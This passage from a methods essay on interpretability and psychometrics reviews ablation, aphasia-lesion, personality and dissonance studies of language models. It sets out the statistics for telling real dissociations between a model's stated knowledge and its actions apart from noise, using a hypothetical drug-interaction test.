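The simplest method sets the chosen activations to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations are seldom zero in normal operation, so the unusual value itself may do harm. The model could then fail at a task that doesn't depend on the ablated part. It is safer to copy in the activations from a similar prompt with a different answer. If a neuron helps the model add 86 and 15, giving it the value it has for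 86 and 16 should push the answer from 101 towards 102.

Han and colleagues used this method to test whether language models have specialized parts like those of the human brain. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these domains with a different network in the brain. The researchers tested six models with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters.

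To find the important neurons for each task, they estimated the effect of every neuron as

effect = (activation on original prompt − activation on altered prompt) × gradient,

where the gradient is the amount by which the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of activation. Suppose one neuron's activation differs by 3 between the prompts but its gradient is 0.01, and another's differs by only 1 but its gradient is 0.5. The estimates are 0.03 and 0.5, so the second neuron matters more although it responds less. This addresses the weakness of probes, which can succeed using neurons of the first kind.

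Han and colleagues then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations, and measured the model's accuracy on a different task. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
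|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, but the averages form a crossover double dissociation between language and the kinds of reasoning.

Tasks in the same domain may group together only because their prompts look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for example, use the same prompt layout. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and compared the result with the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39, while grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. They also ran the neuron analysis on GPT-2, an old model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, and found little grouping apart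 from language. Similar wording may therefore explain some of the pattern, but apparently not all of it.

The size of the effect depends on the method. Copying in activations from an altered prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead used average activations in one of the models, the drops within domains were only about 2 to 8 points, though still larger than the drops across domains. In the same model, ablating the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% cut accuracy by 43 points within domains and 17 across them, so the specialization is strongest in a small share of the neurons.

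Han and colleagues also give an example in free text. After they ablated language neurons, a model correctly explained how heat changes a rubber band but made grammatical errors. After they ablated physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. The contrast is striking, but it comes from one model's answers to one question.

### Why another study found less separation

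Hanna and colleagues had found less clear-cut results in five smaller models. They compared formal language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance when everything outside it receives activations from an altered prompt. Ablating a few neurons shows that they are necessary for a task, but a circuit must also be sufficient or nearly sufficient for it.

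Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap between a formal and a functional circuit was 0.11, which is low, as expected of separate systems. But the median between two formal circuits was only 0.15, so there was no sign of a single language system that handles all the formal tasks.

The result changed somewhat when Hanna and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. On a scale where 1 is the full model's performance, the median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional. When one was formal and the other functional, it was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. All of these scores are low, but an analysis that grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them put the formal tasks together.

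The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A circuit that can perform a task has to include components that many tasks use, and every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's feed-forward blocks, which contain the neurons that Han and colleagues studied. Choosing only the 0.1% of neurons with the largest effects leaves out many of these shared components. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from 0.1% to 5%, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains fell from about 4 to 1.4. A researcher who reports "separate systems" in a model should therefore say what share of the model's components they counted.

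### Damaged models and patients with aphasia

Some researchers compare damaged models directly with patients. People with aphasia have lost some of their ability to use language, often after a stroke, and researchers have long used their errors as evidence about how the mind produces words. Saying "dog" for "cat" suggests trouble choosing a word by its meaning, while saying "mat" suggests trouble with the word's sounds.

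Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added random noise to the parameters of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and had it name 175 pictures. They compared its responses with those of 88 patients. Because the model does not assemble words from speech sounds, they predicted that its errors of meaning would occur on the same pictures as the patients', but that its errors of sound would not. Six of the eight response categories correlated significantly, at 0.32 to 0.50. The other two, which they had expected not to correlate, were real words that sound like the target (0.11) and word-like strings unrelated to it (0.08).

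Making a prediction from the model's known design is a strength, since it could easily have failed, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. The 95% intervals overlap, running from −0.04 to 0.26 for similar-sounding words and from 0.17 to 0.46 for errors of meaning. Nonwords that sound like the target also correlated, at about 0.35, although sound defines that category too. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction about this category. Some of the correlations may also come from the difficulty of the pictures, since a stethoscope, for example, is hard for both patients and the model. Except when it was giving no response, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's most common error.

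*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches for lesions that imitate particular kinds of aphasia. Researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then silenced attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, until the classifier labelled the model's own story as the target type. This succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target. The imitated types included Broca's aphasia, in which speech is fragmented, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense.

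The success rate is high partly because the classifier that judged the results also guided the choice of heads. Human experts agreed with its labels on 90% of the damaged models' answers, so the resemblance is not just an artifact of the classifier. But the lesions for different types of aphasia overlapped substantially, so opposite symptoms did not require damage to separate parts of the model. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, Roll and colleagues (2026) had concluded that damaged models' errors do not genuinely resemble clinical aphasia. Because the resemblance depends so much on how researchers choose the damage, it is a poor basis for conclusions about how either the model or the brain is organized.

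### Why separate machinery is not divided belief

A model has compartmentalized beliefs in the contradictory sense only if it has two states that are about the same proposition, such as whether nitroglycerin and sildenafil are dangerous together, and that disagree about it. If Han and colleagues are right that language and physical reasoning use largely different neurons, this would not show such a contradiction, because the two sets of neurons do different jobs and can both do them correctly. The human brain also has separate networks for these jobs, and nobody infers from this that people hold contradictory beliefs.

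The argument has the same gap if the ablated parts correspond exactly to tasks A and B. As in Chater's example of two tasks that share nearly all their machinery, a model could have a single store of drug knowledge, with one set of neurons that turns this knowledge into answers and another that turns it into plans. Ablating each set in turn would produce a perfect double dissociation, but the model would still have only one belief about each pair of drugs.

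Divided belief doesn't require separate machinery either. Lewis presumably used the same memory and sense of direction on the train as on the street, but a different map of Princeton. A language model could use the same neurons in both tasks, with one pattern of activity when it answers a question about a pair and a contradictory pattern when it plans. So even complete overlap between the neurons used in the two tasks wouldn't rule out contradictory beliefs.

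Modular processing might make divided belief more likely, since separate parts can store different information. It is reasonable to look for divided belief on these grounds, and the next step is to find out what the parts represent.

### An ablation result about belief

For the drug test, the experimenter should start with pairs that the model handles correctly in both tasks, since a lesion can't reveal a loss where there is nothing to lose. For each pair, the experimenter finds the neurons that distinguish it from its safe partner, once in questions and once in plans. The ablation should then use new wordings, such as brand names, so that a loss isn't tied to a single sentence. The experimenter also has to test unrelated questions and plans. Different explanations predict different results:

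| What the ablation removes | Questions about the pair | Plans involving the pair | Unrelated questions | Unrelated plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery for answering questions | worse | same | worse | same |
| Machinery for planning | same | worse | same | worse |
| One store of knowledge about the pair | worse | worse | same | same |
| A store that only answers use | worse | same | same | same |
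| A store that only plans use | same | worse | same | same |

If the experimenter finds one lesion that fits the fourth row and another that fits the fifth, the model plausibly has two representations of the same danger. Ablating equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons should not produce the same pattern. The experimenter could also check the method on a model trained to have two such representations.

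Two representations could still agree. To look for a contradiction, the experimenter has to return to the 16 pairs that the model calls dangerous but still combines in its plans, and check whether its planning contradicts the information about the danger or only lacks it.

Replacing activations can help to distinguish these cases. While the model plans for the patient on nitroglycerin, the experimenter replaces the activity in the plan-only store with the store's activity for two invented drugs, about which the model has no information. If the planning process lacked information about the original pair, the plans should change little. If it was relying on information that the pair is safe, the model should plan more hesitantly, perhaps by recommending that a pharmacist check the combination.

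The experimenter can then insert the activity from a pair that the model recognizes as dangerous even when planning. If that store guides the plans, the model should stop prescribing sildenafil and give the danger as its reason, while its direct answers stay the same. The change should also affect other decisions that depend on the same fact, such as ordering the drug with a tool call or checking a colleague's plan. Otherwise the experimenter may only have triggered a habit of printing warnings. If the model now also withholds sildenafil from the matched patient on a beta blocker, the inserted activity has made it more cautious in general rather than changing a belief about one pair of drugs.

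## Making the two tasks comparable

A model that calls nitroglycerin and sildenafil dangerous together and then prescribes both has contradicted itself only if the question and the care plan depend on the same claim. Even then, the tasks may differ in ways that have nothing to do with belief. An experimenter should try to match them in six respects:

| What should match | How tasks A and B differ | A closer match |
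|---|---|---|
| Proposition | A asks if a pair is dangerous; B depends on whether this patient should get it | Use pairs that pharmacists would never combine for this patient |
| Specificity | A concerns two drugs in general; B concerns one person and dose | Name the same patient and dose in the question |
| Difficulty | B also requires choosing treatments | Compare with another hazard that needs as much attention |
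| Answer format | A takes a word; B takes a page | Ask for a one-letter choice in both |
| Context | Only B includes a medical history | Put the same history before the question |
| Reliability | Plans may vary more than short answers | Repeat both tasks until the scores are stable |

The first row matters because prescribing a dangerous drug pair is sometimes correct. Aspirin and warfarin together raise the risk of serious bleeding, yet doctors give both to some patients with mechanical heart valves. A model can correctly label this pair dangerous and also correctly include it in such a patient's plan.

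The experimenter can't easily make a question as hard as a plan, but can measure how much planning lowers the model's accuracy. Suppose each patient history also mentions a penicillin allergy and an infection that penicillin would treat. If the model catches the allergy in 95% of questions and 60% of plans, and the drug interaction in 94% and 58%, planning lowers both rates by about the same amount. The drop then probably comes from planning, not from how the model stores facts about drug pairs.

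Reliability is the correlation that a measure would have with a repetition of itself. Low reliability makes related things look unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 shows up as 0.29.

### Broad traits and single tasks

Specificity is central to a dispute about whether models behave as they describe themselves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) reported a dissociation between models' self-descriptions and their behavior. They first gave two questionnaires to six base models and the chat versions of the same six. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, three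 times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

In self-reports, the chat versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less on five of the six traits. Their traits also correlated much as they do in people. For example, higher conscientiousness accompanied higher self-regulation.

Twelve chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk-taking task, a model was told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, then chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In the social bias task, it matched names from two social groups with favourable or unfavourable words. In the honesty task, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. One score measured how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and another measured how well the two ratings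 agreed. In the sycophancy task, it judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after a user disagreed.

Research on people suggests which direction the relation should take for most combinations of trait and task. For instance, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Only about 24% of the relations in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its relations in the expected direction.

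Han and colleagues also told models, in three different ways, to be agreeable or self-regulated. This changed the models' self-descriptions a great deal. The agreeable persona significantly affected sycophancy in some versions and had no effect in others, and the self-regulated persona had no significant effect on risk-taking.

The persona result is more persuasive because it shows an instruction changing models' self-descriptions without a matching change in their behaviour. The correlations are harder to interpret because, even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, so it usually explains at most 4% of the variation.

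Another mismatch is that research on personality mostly compares different people, while the scores for individual models compare runs of one model under different settings. The human equivalent would be to ask whether a woman turns over fewer cards on days when she describes herself as slightly more cautious. Chat training had also made the self-descriptions more uniform, which left less variation that could correlate with behaviour. The study gives good reason not to use personality questionnaires to predict what a model will do, but it is much weaker evidence on whether separate states guide its words and its actions.

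### Intentions about the same task

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about specificity in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. All seven original researchers took part, with one new colleague, so the paper revises their own claim and is not an independent check.

Questions based on the theory of planned behaviour replaced questions about broad traits. The theory predicts an action from the person's intention to do it and from related attitudes. Each question specifies a target, an action, a context and a time. For example, a model rates its intention to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than its general caution. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

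Eleven models answered the questions and did four tasks, either in one conversation or in separate conversations with the same settings. The table shows how strongly self-report and behaviour correlated within each model, on average:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

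In a shared conversation, the average was 0.25 over all four tasks and 0.40 without the bias task. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative relation for bias, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The relation is stable, but taking the models' stated intentions at face value would lead to the wrong prediction.

The Big Five did no better in a shared conversation than before. On the other three tasks, the best trait reached only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 correlations, three were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance.

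The specific questions made the difference, perhaps because they measure the right thing, or perhaps because they influence the model's behavior in the task. A statement about flipping cards carefully is still in the context when the cards appear, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, which removes that influence, most of the dissociation came back. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a positive relation overall. For Qwen 235B, which had looked most human in the earlier study, the relation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Adding personas did not restore the relation in any model.

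The tasks failed for different reasons, however. In the sycophancy task, the self-reports were fairly stable between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but the behaviour was not (−0.02). For Qwen 235B, the correlation for behaviour was −0.96, which is too strong to be noise. The settings where the model gave in to the user more often with the questionnaire in its context were those where it gave in less often without it, so the context had changed the behaviour itself.

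In the card game, the weak correlation between self-reports and behaviour (0.12) may only reflect unreliable measurement. Between the two arrangements, self-reports correlated at 0.23 and behaviour at 0.41. If we treat these as rough reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would appear as √(0.23 × 0.41), or 0.31. The true correlation could then be about 0.4, so this task is poor evidence of a dissociation. Honesty is the clearest case in which matching the question to the behaviour removed most of the apparent gap, even across conversations.

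### Answers that follow the scale

A respondent may prefer one end of a scale, or the word "yes", regardless of what is being asked. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measured this response bias in 56 chat models using pairs of opposite items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", which both measure neuroticism. A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second, but a respondent who prefers the high end of the scale will agree with both.

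Let F be a model's average answer to items like the first, R its average answer to items like the second, and m the middle of the scale. Then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the worry items and 3.8 on the calm ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3.2, close to neutral, and its bias is 1 point. A researcher who used only the worry items would report that the model is very anxious.

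The two averages should move in opposite directions if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and together if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. Across the Big Five, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the differences between models to bias, compared with 9–16% of those between people. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but excluding them didn't change the direction of any result. Proprietary models were generally less biased than open ones but still showed some bias.

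These shares describe differences between models, so they would also be high if every model had the same personality. Even that would not support the published profiles, because the models' trait scores were mostly near the middle of the scale and so indicate few pronounced traits.

Response bias can also make a bad measure look reliable. When nearly all the items were keyed in the same direction, the average correlation between a model's answers to different items was 0.61, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. It fell to about zero when half the items were keyed in each direction. Behavioural tasks had the same problem. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose the letter B will appear to prefer risk.

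If a questionnaire score mostly reflects a preference for high numbers, we have no reason to expect it to predict behaviour in a card game. Response bias may therefore explain part of the gap between self-report and behaviour, even if there is no division between what a model says and what guides its actions.

Balancing the items doesn't remove every bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, 2024) reported that GPT-4's answers to a Big Five questionnaire shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations because of a tendency to give socially desirable answers. A model with this tendency will disagree that it worries and agree that it stays calm, so the formulas above count the tendency as part of the trait.

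In the drug test, the experimenter should ask whether a pair is dangerous in half the questions and whether it is safe in the other half. Suppose the model says yes to "dangerous" for 90% of the dangerous pairs, but also says yes to "safe" for 40% of them. With yes scored as 1, no as 0, and the midpoint at 0.5, the formulas give a corrected score of 0.75 and a bias of 0.15. If the model also catches 75% of the dangers in its plans, the correction removes an apparent gap of 15 points between the two tasks.

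### The same questions in another format

An apparent loss of ability can depend on the format of the answer. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several models to reason in Greek. All 12 of the retrained versions they compared did worse than the original models on common-sense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 percentage points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and required only the letter of the answer, the retrained versions scored 1.7 points higher than the originals.

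On 300 questions, 3.0 points is nine answers and 1.7 points is about five. Retraining one model with only the random seed changed had moved a broader score by as much as 7.7 points, so we can't tell from either figure which models have better common sense. The agreement among 12 versions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because versions built from the same original model are all compared with the same score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew the claim of a loss. They work for the company that released the retrained models, so they had an interest in finding no loss, but the numbers support the withdrawal.

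Their maths results are a clearer case. The original Qwen model got 92.9% right and the retrained one 83.3%. Among answers that contained the final line the prompt asked for, the figures were 96.0% and 95.8%. Some of the other answers may have lacked the line because the model was struggling with a hard problem, so this second comparison probably makes the retrained model look better than it is. Even so, much of the 9.6-point gap seems to come from how the retrained model presented its answers.

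Requiring shorter answers doesn't always make the comparison fairer. On logic problems, the letter-only format lowered an original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because the model had no room to work the problem out. The same could happen with drug pairs whose danger has to be inferred from several facts.

Scoring programs can also introduce errors. An early version of the Greek scoring program took the last option a model mentioned as its answer, so a model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong could lose the point. A program that searches care plans for "sildenafil" would make a similar mistake with a plan that mentions the drug to rule it out.

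### Whether logically equivalent tasks are equivalent enough

Researchers can try to avoid these problems by giving two tasks the same logical structure. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues did this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), using a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. In the first task, a character stands next to a box, and a basket is about 50 steps away. Each may contain apples, oranges or both. The model reads what the character likes and what he believes is in each container, then predicts which one he will open. The second task replaces the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and replaces the fruits with action and romance.

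Muchovej and colleagues compared the model's predictions with several sets of rules. In both tasks, the predictions best matched a set that combines beliefs, desires and costs the way people are thought to. But the match was weaker for films, and the model's predictions in the two tasks correlated at only 0.48. When the model worked backwards from an action, its inferences about beliefs agreed fairly well between the tasks (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly agreed at all (0.18). The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract theory of how minds produce behaviour.

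The two tasks are not quite equivalent. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take just the apple from a box that contains both, but someone who likes action and dislikes romance can't watch just the action in an action-romance film. So if the nearer option is mixed and the farther one contains only what the person likes, they should open the nearer box, but they might sensibly wait for the later film.

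We can estimate the effect of this flaw. Under the human-like rules, the character goes to the far container in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. If he also waits for a film he will fully enjoy, he picks the later screening in six. A perfectly consistent respondent who reasoned this way would show a correlation of about 0.78 between the tasks, whereas the researchers expected one close to 1. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 is well below 0.78, so the flaw explains only part of the inconsistency.

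People are also inconsistent across problems with the same logic. In the Wason selection task, they do much better with a rule about who may drink alcohol than with one about letters and numbers, and psychologists have long disagreed about why. Logically equivalent tasks have the same correct answers but can still differ in familiarity and difficulty. The rules used to judge GPT-4o give identical answers in both tasks by design, so they can't show how consistent people would be.

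The drug test needs a human baseline for the same reason. If pharmacists writing full care plans under similar conditions also miss dangers that they recognize when asked directly, a similar gap in a model is not evidence of anything unusual.

### An essay that stays in the context

According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and they often resolve the conflict by changing the belief. People who write an essay against their own opinion tend to move towards the view they argued for, especially if they feel they chose to write it.

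Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o, which they summarize in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025). The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluated him. Its evaluations moved in the direction of the essay, and moved further when the prompt had ostensibly let it choose which essay to write. The Harvard Gazette introduced the findings in *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) by remarking that AI can apparently rival people at being irrational.

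Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, suspected that the essay would have the same effect whoever wrote it, because it stays in the context while the model evaluates Putin. They repeated the first experiment three times, and in half the conditions the user supplied the finished essay. The evaluations shifted toward the essay's position every time, even when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single block of text. A model that didn't write the essay has no action of its own to reconcile with its opinion, so dissonance can't explain the shift in those conditions.

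This is a strong objection to the first finding, but it doesn't address the second, because Cummins and colleagues didn't vary whether the model had a choice. They answer the second with a more general argument that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and that an offer of choice is one more change to the prompt. That may be true, but it would apply to any result. It shifts the burden of proof to Lehr's group without explaining why an offer of choice should strengthen the essay's effect.

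Lehr and colleagues reply that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and had stated that the results do not indicate sentience. They also present new data that, in their view, invalidate the evidence against them.

The most useful experiment would vary both choice and authorship while keeping the essay text the same. Dissonance theory predicts that choice matters more when the model wrote the essay. If telling the model "you may pick either essay" strengthens the effect just as much when a user pastes in the text, the wording is enough to explain the increase. Even a result in favour of dissonance would be weak evidence of lasting attitudes, since both the essay and its effect are gone in a new conversation.

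The drug test would have a similar problem if both tasks were given in the same conversation, because a model that has just put sildenafil in a plan may defend that choice when asked about it.

### Changing one feature at a time

Separate conversations avoid this problem but still leave a short question on one side and a long plan on the other. The experimenter can connect them with intermediate tasks, each of which changes as little as possible. Suppose the results are these:

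| Task | Dangers recognized |
|---|---|
| Question about the two drugs, with no patient | 95% |
| One-letter judgment after the patient's history: would sildenafil be dangerous for this patient? | 72% |
| One-letter decision after the same history: should this patient get sildenafil or a referral to a specialist? | 70% |
| Full care plan after the same history | 55% |

The total gap is 40 points. Adding the history and making the question specific to the patient together account for 23 of them, perhaps because the model has to find nitroglycerin in a long list of medicines. Writing a full plan accounts for another 15. The step from judging to deciding, which comes closest to the difference between what the model says and what it acts on, accounts for only 2.

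If separate beliefs guide answers and actions, there should be a large drop at that step. If the drop appeared there instead, the experimenter could swap the letters A and B in half the items to rule out a preference for one letter, and check whether the same drop appears with the penicillin allergy. If it does, the model is probably just worse at making decisions than judgments. If the drop appears only with the drug pairs, an explanation specific to the model's knowledge of those drugs becomes much more plausible.

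## Separating a dissociation from sampling noise

Even between perfectly matched tasks, random sampling produces apparent contradictions. If a model has an 80% chance of recognizing the danger of each drug pair in either task, and the experimenter runs each task once on all 100 pairs, the average result is this:

| | Plan avoids the danger | Plan misses the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered correctly | 64 | 16 |
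| Question answered wrongly | 16 | 4 |

The 16 pairs in the top right look like dangers the model can identify but doesn't act on. The 16 in the bottom left look like dangers it acts on but can't identify. An experimenter who reported both groups would seem to have found opposite dissociations, even though the model is equally likely to succeed at both tasks.

Comparing the sizes of the two groups is more informative. If they are about equal, the results give no sign of a difference between the tasks. If the model succeeds on 16 pairs only in questions and on 2 only in plans, chance is a poor explanation, because 18 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly only about once in 760 attempts. The model does better on questions overall, but the experimenter still can't tell which of the 16 pairs reflect that difference, because some would be there by chance anyway.

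Conclusions about individual pairs require repeated runs. With 20 runs of each task, the standard error of the difference (roughly the size of a typical chance gap) is

√(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) ≈ 0.13

A gap passes the usual 5% test if it is about twice this large, or 25 percentage points (five answers out of 20). Even if no real difference exists, about five of the 100 pairs will pass. The experimenter can guard against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but with 20 runs, a pair then needs a gap of 44 points to pass, so the test will miss many real differences.

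### Choosing pairs after seeing the results

Picking out the pairs that the model failed in one task and then checking how it did on them in the other can also produce a false dissociation. Suppose that in both tasks the model recognizes 50 well-known dangers 90% of the time and 50 obscure ones 50% of the time. In one run of task B, it misses about 30 dangers, 5 well known and 25 obscure. When the experimenter asks about those 30 pairs directly, the model gets about 17 right. The experimenter could report that the model knew 57% of the dangers it had missed in its plans. But if the model wrote new plans for the same 30 pairs, it would also avoid about 57% of the dangers.

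The cause is regression to the mean. Some of the 30 pairs are hard, but others were only unlucky, and bad luck in one run doesn't carry over to the next. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes the same error in studies of unconscious perception and learning, which compare how well people perform a task with how aware they are of what they saw or learned. If people are somewhat aware on average, researchers often keep only the participants, trials or items with no measured awareness, and test whether performance on those is still better than chance. But some of them scored zero on awareness through bad luck, so good performance on them may not require an unconscious process.

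*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* adds that regression to the mean also occurs backwards in time. Cases with extreme scores in a second run had more moderate scores in the first, so the change between runs is not evidence that anything happened to the subject in between.

The experimenter can solve most of this problem by using one set of runs to find suspicious pairs and a fresh set to measure the gap on them. If the 16 pairs in the table's top right corner were there by luck alone, the model would get about 80% of them right on each task in the fresh runs. If it again answers the questions correctly but writes dangerous plans, selection can't explain the gap.

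### Testing the difference itself

A model can score significantly above chance on task A but not on task B, even when the two scores do not differ significantly from each other. Suppose each question has two options, so that guessing is right half the time. A score of 15 out of 20 on task A is significantly better than guessing, but 14 out of 20 on task B is not. A researcher might then report that the model has the knowledge in one task and lacks it in the other, based on a difference of one answer.

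By the conventional criteria neuropsychologists used to apply, a patient shows a classical dissociation if the patient is impaired on one task and within normal limits on the other. In *Wanted*, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003) added the requirement that the patient's scores on the two tasks differ significantly from each other. They also defined a strong dissociation, in which the patient is impaired on both tasks but significantly more on one. Their tests allow for uncertainty in the average and spread of the healthy comparison group, which is usually small.

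Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single-case studies*, simulated patients and healthy controls to measure how often each set of criteria produces a false dissociation. The conventional criteria often did so for healthy people, and even more often for patients with equal deficits on both tasks. Criteria that also required a test of the difference between the two task scores had low error rates for healthy people and acceptable ones for the patients.

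Measurement error can make equal deficits look like a dissociation. If a patient's true ability is exactly at the cut-off for impairment on both tasks, the patient has a 50% chance of scoring below the cut-off on each. If the errors on the two tasks are independent, half of all test sessions will produce one normal score and one impaired one.

For the drug test, the experimenter can treat one pair as the patient and a set of other medical hazards, such as allergies, as the healthy controls. Suppose 20 control hazards and the nitroglycerin pair score as follows:

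| | Task A (questions) | Task B (plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the controls | 90% | 65% |
| Standard deviation of the controls | 5 points | 10 points |
| Nitroglycerin and sildenafil | 88% | 40% |
| Distance from the average, in standard deviations (z) | −0.4 | −2.5 |

The pair is normal on questions and clearly impaired on plans, so it meets the conventional criteria. A simple test of the difference, which Crawford and Garthwaite later refined, is

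t = (z for A − z for B) / √((2 − 2r)(n + 1)/n)

where n is the number of controls and r is the correlation between their scores on the two tasks. If r is 0.5, t is 2.1/1.02, or 2.05. With 20 controls it has to exceed 2.09, so the pair narrowly fails. A gap of 48 points sounds decisive, but the controls already have a gap of 25, and hazards vary a good deal in how much harder they are in a plan.

Failing the test doesn't show that the pair is ordinary. With several hundred controls and the same averages, the result would narrowly pass. When a result is this close to passing, the sensible response is to collect more controls.

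### Equal damage with unequal effects

Some differences are perfectly repeatable and still arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with one middle layer of 200 units to form English plurals and past tenses. Many psychologists thought that people form regular words such as "houses" by a rule and retrieve irregular ones such as "mice" from memory, partly because some patients have more trouble with regular forms and others with irregular ones. The network had only one mechanism for both. After training, it correctly formed 99% of regular nouns, 97% of regular verbs, 90% of irregular verbs and 77% of irregular nouns.

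Juola and Plunkett then damaged the same network 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3% of its connections. They expressed each score as a percentage of the undamaged network's score for that kind of word. The scores formed a lopsided bell curve, with most networks moderately impaired and a few impaired very mildly or severely. Scores on different kinds of word were only partly correlated, so a few lesions hurt regular verbs much more than irregular nouns, while others did the opposite. Two networks with these opposite patterns look like a textbook double dissociation, although both lost the same share of connections from a system with a single mechanism.

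Juola and Plunkett suggest that the same thing could happen in a hospital. Most people with head injuries have an unremarkable mixture of symptoms, but doctors publish reports on the rare patients who don't, so journal readers see only the two ends of the bell curve.

The irregular nouns are a weak point in this demonstration. The training set contained only 26, and the undamaged network got 20 of them right, so losing one noun lowered the score by five points. Some of the spread may come from testing so few words. Juola and Plunkett also identified the dissociations from scatter plots and did not count how many would pass a formal test like Crawford's. However, *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* also describes opposite losses, of abstract and concrete words, in networks without separate modules.

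Running each damaged network again would not remove these differences, because the same lesion produces the same errors every time. The researcher needs to know the range of effects that equally severe lesions have. If an experimenter ablates part of a language model and its plans get worse while its answers don't, the experimenter should compare that result with the results of hundreds of random ablations of the same size. If the experimenter tried 500 ablations and reported the most striking result, it should be compared with the most striking result from 500 random ablations.

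The chance of finding opposite extremes also depends on how closely the two scores are correlated. *Quantifying dissociations in neuropsychological research* (2003) introduced a way to account for this correlation when calculating the probability of a double dissociation. Suppose a researcher counts cases that score more than one standard deviation above average on one task and more than one below on the other. If the scores are normally distributed and unrelated, about 5% of cases will qualify. If they correlate at 0.5, fewer than 1% will. A few such cases among 100 drug pairs would therefore be surprising only if the two tasks were fairly closely correlated.

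### Where the variation comes from

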